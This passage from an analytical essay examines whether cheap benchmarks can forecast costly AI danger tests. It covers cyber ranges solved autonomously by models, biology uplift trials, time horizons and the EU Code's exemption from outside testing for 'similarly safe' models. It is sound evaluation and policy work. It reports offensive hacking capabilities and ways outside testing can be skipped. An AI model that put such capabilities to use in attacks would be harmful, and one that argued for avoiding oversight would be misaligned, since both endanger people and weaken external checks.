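$$B_{\text{cheap}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & \rho^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_{\delta} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \sigma_\delta^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

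with the cheap test in the first row and column. Each matrix can have its own kernel, so two models may have similar cheap scores but very different corrections.

If the cheap test has no noise and the new model has taken it, running the cheap test on more models doesn't improve the forecast. All the remaining uncertainty is about $\rho$ and $\delta$, and only runs of the costly test can reduce it.

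In this invented example, the cheap test's score is the percentage of short hacking tasks a model solved, and the costly test's score is the percentage of steps it completed in an attack on a simulated network.

| AI model | Short tasks | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 12 |
| B | 60 | 16 |
| C | 80 | 32 |
| D | 90 | ? |

The best-fitting slope is 0.5. Subtracting half of each short-task score from the network score leaves corrections of −8, −14 and −8, which average −10. The prediction for D is therefore 0.5 × 90 − 10 = 35.

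If D is C's successor, its correction may resemble C's, which is 2 points above the average. If the corrections of successive models have a correlation of 0.5, the prediction for D rises to 36. But three models are too few to tell whether that correlation is 0.5 or zero.

They can't show how large the corrections usually are, either. The slope and the average correction use up two of the three results, which leaves only one number for estimating the spread. The standard formula for a regression forecast then gives a 95% range of plus or minus 98 points, wider than the whole scale. The range would shrink quickly if more models had taken the costly test:

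| Models with a costly result | 95% range around the prediction for D |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±98 points |
| 5 | ±21 points |
| 10 | ±14 points |
| 30 | ±11 points |
| No limit | ±10 points |

These figures assume that the corrections are independent and vary as much as those of A, B and C seem to. The last row is the spread of $\delta$. A forecaster can get below that spread only with results from models closely related to the new one or with a better cheap test.

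Engineers have an easier problem. Forrester, in *Black-box calibration for complex systems simulation*, corrected a fast two-dimensional airflow program in this way, using sparse data from physical experiments or more complex programs. Both sources describe airflow around the same shape, so the correction probably changes smoothly as the shape changes. Engineers can also choose which shapes to study with the experiment or complex program, whereas AI testers can only test the models that exist, and $\delta$ may change abruptly from one model to the next.

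### Short hacking tasks and simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses both kinds of hacking test. Its short tasks each need a few specific skills, such as reverse engineering. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for the institute's hardest range. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never did.

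*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. The median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Even with 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 78%.

The Institute had turned off OpenAI's cyber safeguards and cut the range off from the internet. No security team was watching for intruders. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route for the models to find. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems than the Institute intended, though they still had no login credentials. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different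 prompts, so part of the gap between the models may come from the limits of the test.

#### Did the cheap scores foretell the jump?

Working with OpenAI, the security company Irregular ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on three other sets of hacking tests. The table compares the success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* with those on Zero Energy.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
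| Short tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Attacks on real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% |

Every score rose, so the cheap tests correctly showed which model was better. But they gave little indication of how much the Zero Energy score would rise. To predict the 100-point rise on Zero Energy from the 6-point rise on the first kind of short task, $\rho$ would have to be about 17. For the multi-stage scenarios, it would have to be about 3. A forecaster could not have learned either value, because no model had attempted Zero Energy before.

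People who had far more information than these scores were also surprised. Constantin quotes Henry de Zoete, the Institute's chief executive, as saying they had expected the range to hold for a lot longer.

One reason for the jump may be that a network attack succeeds only if every step does. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like The Last Ones, one of the Institute's earlier ranges, and the steps are independent. A model that succeeds at each step 85% of the time completes the whole attack in 0.6% of runs. At 94% per step it completes 14%, and at 99% it completes 72%. Real models can retry a failed step, so their success rates would be higher, but a small rise near the top of the short-task scale could still produce a large one on the range. A single scale factor can't represent this relationship. The logit transform that BenchPress uses would help, except when a model scores 100%, because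 the transformed score is then infinite.

The AI Security Institute's short tasks had reached this limit by May 2026. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in the suite every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time, so even a much better model could hardly have scored higher on them. Yet Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in only 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

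The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6% on the expert level of another set of short tasks, though Mythos Preview did better on the range. Both differences could be due to chance, and the scores for Mythos Preview may come from different checkpoints. The Institute had tested an earlier checkpoint that did worse, and only the newer one solved the Institute's second range, Cooling Tower.

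#### Models that do worse on the longer test

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show more clearly that the correction $\delta$ varies with the type of model. In the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on a range called The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range. A forecaster who learned $\delta$ from Claude models would have overestimated how well both open-weight models did on the range.

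The Institute considers the range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they were worse at planning over a long task. If planning is the cause, a cheap test of long-term planning in another area might improve the forecast more than another set of hacking tasks would.

The short tasks may not save much computing either. The Institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or at most 875 million tokens. Ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens each, use at most a billion. Building a range takes more work than running the tests. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and predicting its results doesn't save that time, because someone has to build the range before anyone can learn $\rho$ and $\delta$.

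### Biology questions and laboratory trials

For biological weapons, the cheap test is a set of questions such as WMDP. A costly alternative is a randomized trial in which some novices do laboratory work with help from an AI model and others do it without. The question set measures what the model knows. The trial's result also depends on whether people ask the model the right things, notice its mistakes and have the manual skill to follow its advice, so $\delta$ has to account for these three factors.

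Each trial is also a noisy measurement. Suppose 150 people take part, half of them using AI, and about half of each group completes a task. The difference between the groups then has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so a measured benefit of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

Rare successes are even harder to study. If 5% of people complete a difficult procedure without AI and 10% complete it with AI, a trial would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could show no significant benefit even if the model helps a lot.

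A forecaster would need many such trials, on models with different question scores, to separate noise in the results from real variation in $\delta$. Differences in the tasks, the participants' experience or the help available to the comparison group would add more variation, because the trials would measure slightly different things. Until there are enough comparable trials, a high question score is a good reason to run a trial, but a forecaster can't reliably estimate the trial's result from a question score, whether high or low.

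### Capability indices and time horizons

An AI model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. For example, the AI Security Institute estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. METR makes similar estimates for software tasks. These tests are costly to build because someone has to time experts on long tasks. The Institute timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

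An overall capability index built from public scores might substitute for tests that take more work to run. Epoch AI found that the benchmarks in its index have a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the index, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. These correlations are partly circular because each benchmark is an input to the index. A fair test of how well the index predicts METR's time horizons would use a version built without them.

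Progress over time also inflates the correlation. The Institute calculates that METR's time horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Suppose an index rises just as steadily, and both measures vary around their trends with a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings. Even if those variations are unrelated, the correlation is 0.85 across models released evenly over two years, but only 0.26 across models released evenly over six months. The first figure would look like evidence that the index can replace the time-horizon test, even though the index would add nothing to a prediction based on release date.

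Predictions based on the date don't stay reliable for long, though. In November 2025 the Institute estimated that time horizons for hacking were doubling every 8 months, which multiplies them by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which multiplies them by 5.9 in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then greatly exceeded both trends.

An index is useful for judging roughly which generation a model belongs to. To compare two models of the same generation, a safety tester needs to know whether models that score above the trend for their release date on the index also do so on the costly test. The tester could check this by subtracting the release-date trend from each set of scores and calculating the correlation between the residuals.

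### What the EU's rule allows

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, already allows cheap benchmarks to replace some costly testing. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter reduces some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model", which a developer identifies by comparing it with a reference model.

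The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this knowledge for the developer's own models. There must be no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

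The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question, such as help with cyberattacks:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause that kind of harm.
- Its scores on relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight benchmarks" are all equal to or below those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
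- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The developer has to add a safety margin for measurement error and missing information about the reference model, and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

A developer doesn't need to have independent outside evaluators test a qualifying model for that risk before release. It also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers needn't publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports for qualifying models.

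However, the light benchmarks don't replace the developer's own evaluations. Samwald and colleagues require both internal and outside testing, and the exemption covers only the outside testing. The exemption can still save a lot of time, because the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with each of two recent Claude models.

#### The correction in the EU's rule

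Kennedy and O'Hagan's formula shows what the comparison assumes. The difference between the two models on a costly test is

$$\rho\,\bigl[\text{cheap}(x_{\text{new}}) - \text{cheap}(x_{\text{ref}})\bigr] + \delta(x_{\text{new}}) - \delta(x_{\text{ref}}).$$

If a higher score means more danger and $\rho$ is positive, the benchmark condition ensures that the first part is zero or negative. The other two conditions must ensure that the correction hasn't risen, and they depend on what the developer knows and can foresee.

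Suppose the cheap and costly tests have a correlation of 0.89, as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench do, and the new model ties with the reference on the cheap test. If the two corrections are unrelated, the new model has a 22% chance of being more than half a standard deviation more dangerous on the costly test. If the corrections have a correlation of 0.8, the chance is 4%. To keep the chance that the new model is any more dangerous than the reference to 5%, its score on the cheap test would have to be 1.2 standard deviations below the reference's in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The rule therefore makes the most sense for a model closely related to the reference, such as a smaller version with the same training data and safeguards.

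The rule can weaken when the reference model's score is nearly perfect. If that score is 100%, every later model passes the comparison, however capable it is. The requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should prevent this, but only if developers replace old benchmarks promptly. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three of Irregular's groups of short tasks, so it would have failed a strict comparison with Sol. A developer might have called a rise from 94% to 100% minor, but hardly the rise from 27% to 59% on longer scenarios. Including at least one moderately long test among the light benchmarks would make the rule much safer.

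The wording also suits tests of dangerous capabilities better than tests of behaviour. On a test that counts refusals of harmful requests, a lower score means a less safe model, so the developer would have to reverse the scale first. For tests of over-refusal, it is unclear whether to reverse the scale, because a change in either direction could matter.

If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. The new model can stay on the market during that time unless something else shows that its risks are unacceptable.

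### Quick tests that lead to fuller ones

Developers who sign the EU's Code also run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they choose according to training compute, time, development stage or the number of users. These tests don't have to meet the full standards for evaluations. If the results are worrying, the developer widens its assessment or carries out a full one. A good result doesn't remove the need for a full assessment before release.

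OpenAI did something similar with Astra. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, it rates hacking ability as High or, above that, Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and it continued its assessment. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

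The fuller tests supported that caution. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in November, and the AI Security Institute found that its results on Zero Energy were consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models. To be useful, the preliminary tests only had to show that a model at that level was possible, not predict 11 successes in 11 runs.

| | EU rule on similar models | OpenAI's preliminary tests of Astra |
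|---|---|---|
| Result that changes the decision | Scores no higher than the reference model's | Scores too high to rule out the Critical level |
| Consequence | Less outside testing | More assessment |
| Costliest mistake | A dangerous model avoids outside testing | Testers spend time on a model that is less dangerous than it looked |

OpenAI's approach can also miss a dangerous model if the preliminary scores are too low to raise concern. Capability tests alone are particularly likely to miss a change in how willing a model is to cause harm. The EU's Joint Research Centre has proposed a "dual-trigger" framework that combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks. Because many safety benchmarks are only weakly correlated with each other, the framework would probably need several of them to work well.

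### Choosing the next test or skipping it

A correlation can be strong enough to help decide which tests to run first (triage) but far too weak to justify skipping a test (substitution).

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, meaning that its costly score falls in the top 10%. A tester can afford the costly test for only 30% of models and chooses those with the highest cheap scores. If both scores are normally distributed, the results depend on the correlation like this:

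| Correlation between cheap and costly scores | Dangerous models that get the costly test | Dangerous models among those that skip it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 97% | 0.4% |
| 0.70 | 82% | 2.6% |
| 0.40 | 57% | 6.1% |
| 0 | 30% | 10% |

With a correlation of 0.40, triage finds nearly twice as many dangerous models as random selection would. That is a large gain for a tester with a fixed budget, and it comes from scores that already exist. But 6.1% of the skipped models are dangerous, which isn't much lower than the 10% among all models, so a low score on the cheap test doesn't prove that a model is safe.

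Triage is most useful when there are many candidates, such as dozens of checkpoints from one training run. BenchPress's wide intervals are a serious problem when approving a model, but much less of one when deciding which of ten checkpoints to test first. Testers can also prioritize the models with the most uncertain predictions, because they will learn the most about $\delta$ from those results.

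Testers can correct some of the mistakes made in triage because each costly run shows whether the forecast was right. If several results are much worse than predicted, they can lower the cutoff and test more models. Substitution produces no costly results to compare with the forecasts, so the correlation could weaken for years without anyone noticing, at least until a skipped model caused harm.

There is still a reasonable case for substitution. Specialists may learn almost nothing from repeating a full evaluation on a slightly smaller or weaker copy of a tested model, and they could instead examine a new model that nobody understands. Developers required to run every test on every version might also run them all superficially.

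A developer can compare the cost of the test with the expected loss from skipping it. If $p$ is the chance that the model is dangerous and $L$ is the loss that the test would prevent in that case, skipping makes sense only if $pL$ is less than the cost of testing. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000. If $L$ is $10 million, skipping the test makes sense only if $p$ is below 0.02%. With a cutoff of 30%, no correlation in the table gives a probability that low. Staff time raises the cost of testing, and weeks of specialist work could make skipping the better choice, but the loss from a serious cyberattack could be far higher than $10 million.

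The calculation also needs an accurate value of $p$. As in the earlier example of a safety limit, a weakened correlation can make the risk much larger than the forecaster believes. A developer who wants to skip tests should therefore still run the costly test on a random sample of low-scoring models. If it tested only high scorers, it would have no direct evidence about the kind of model it plans to skip.

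Random checks find large problems more easily than small ones. With a correlation of 0.40, a developer would need to test about 48 of the skipped models to have a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous model. Few developers release that many models, but they could also test checkpoints and fine-tuned versions or pool results with other companies.
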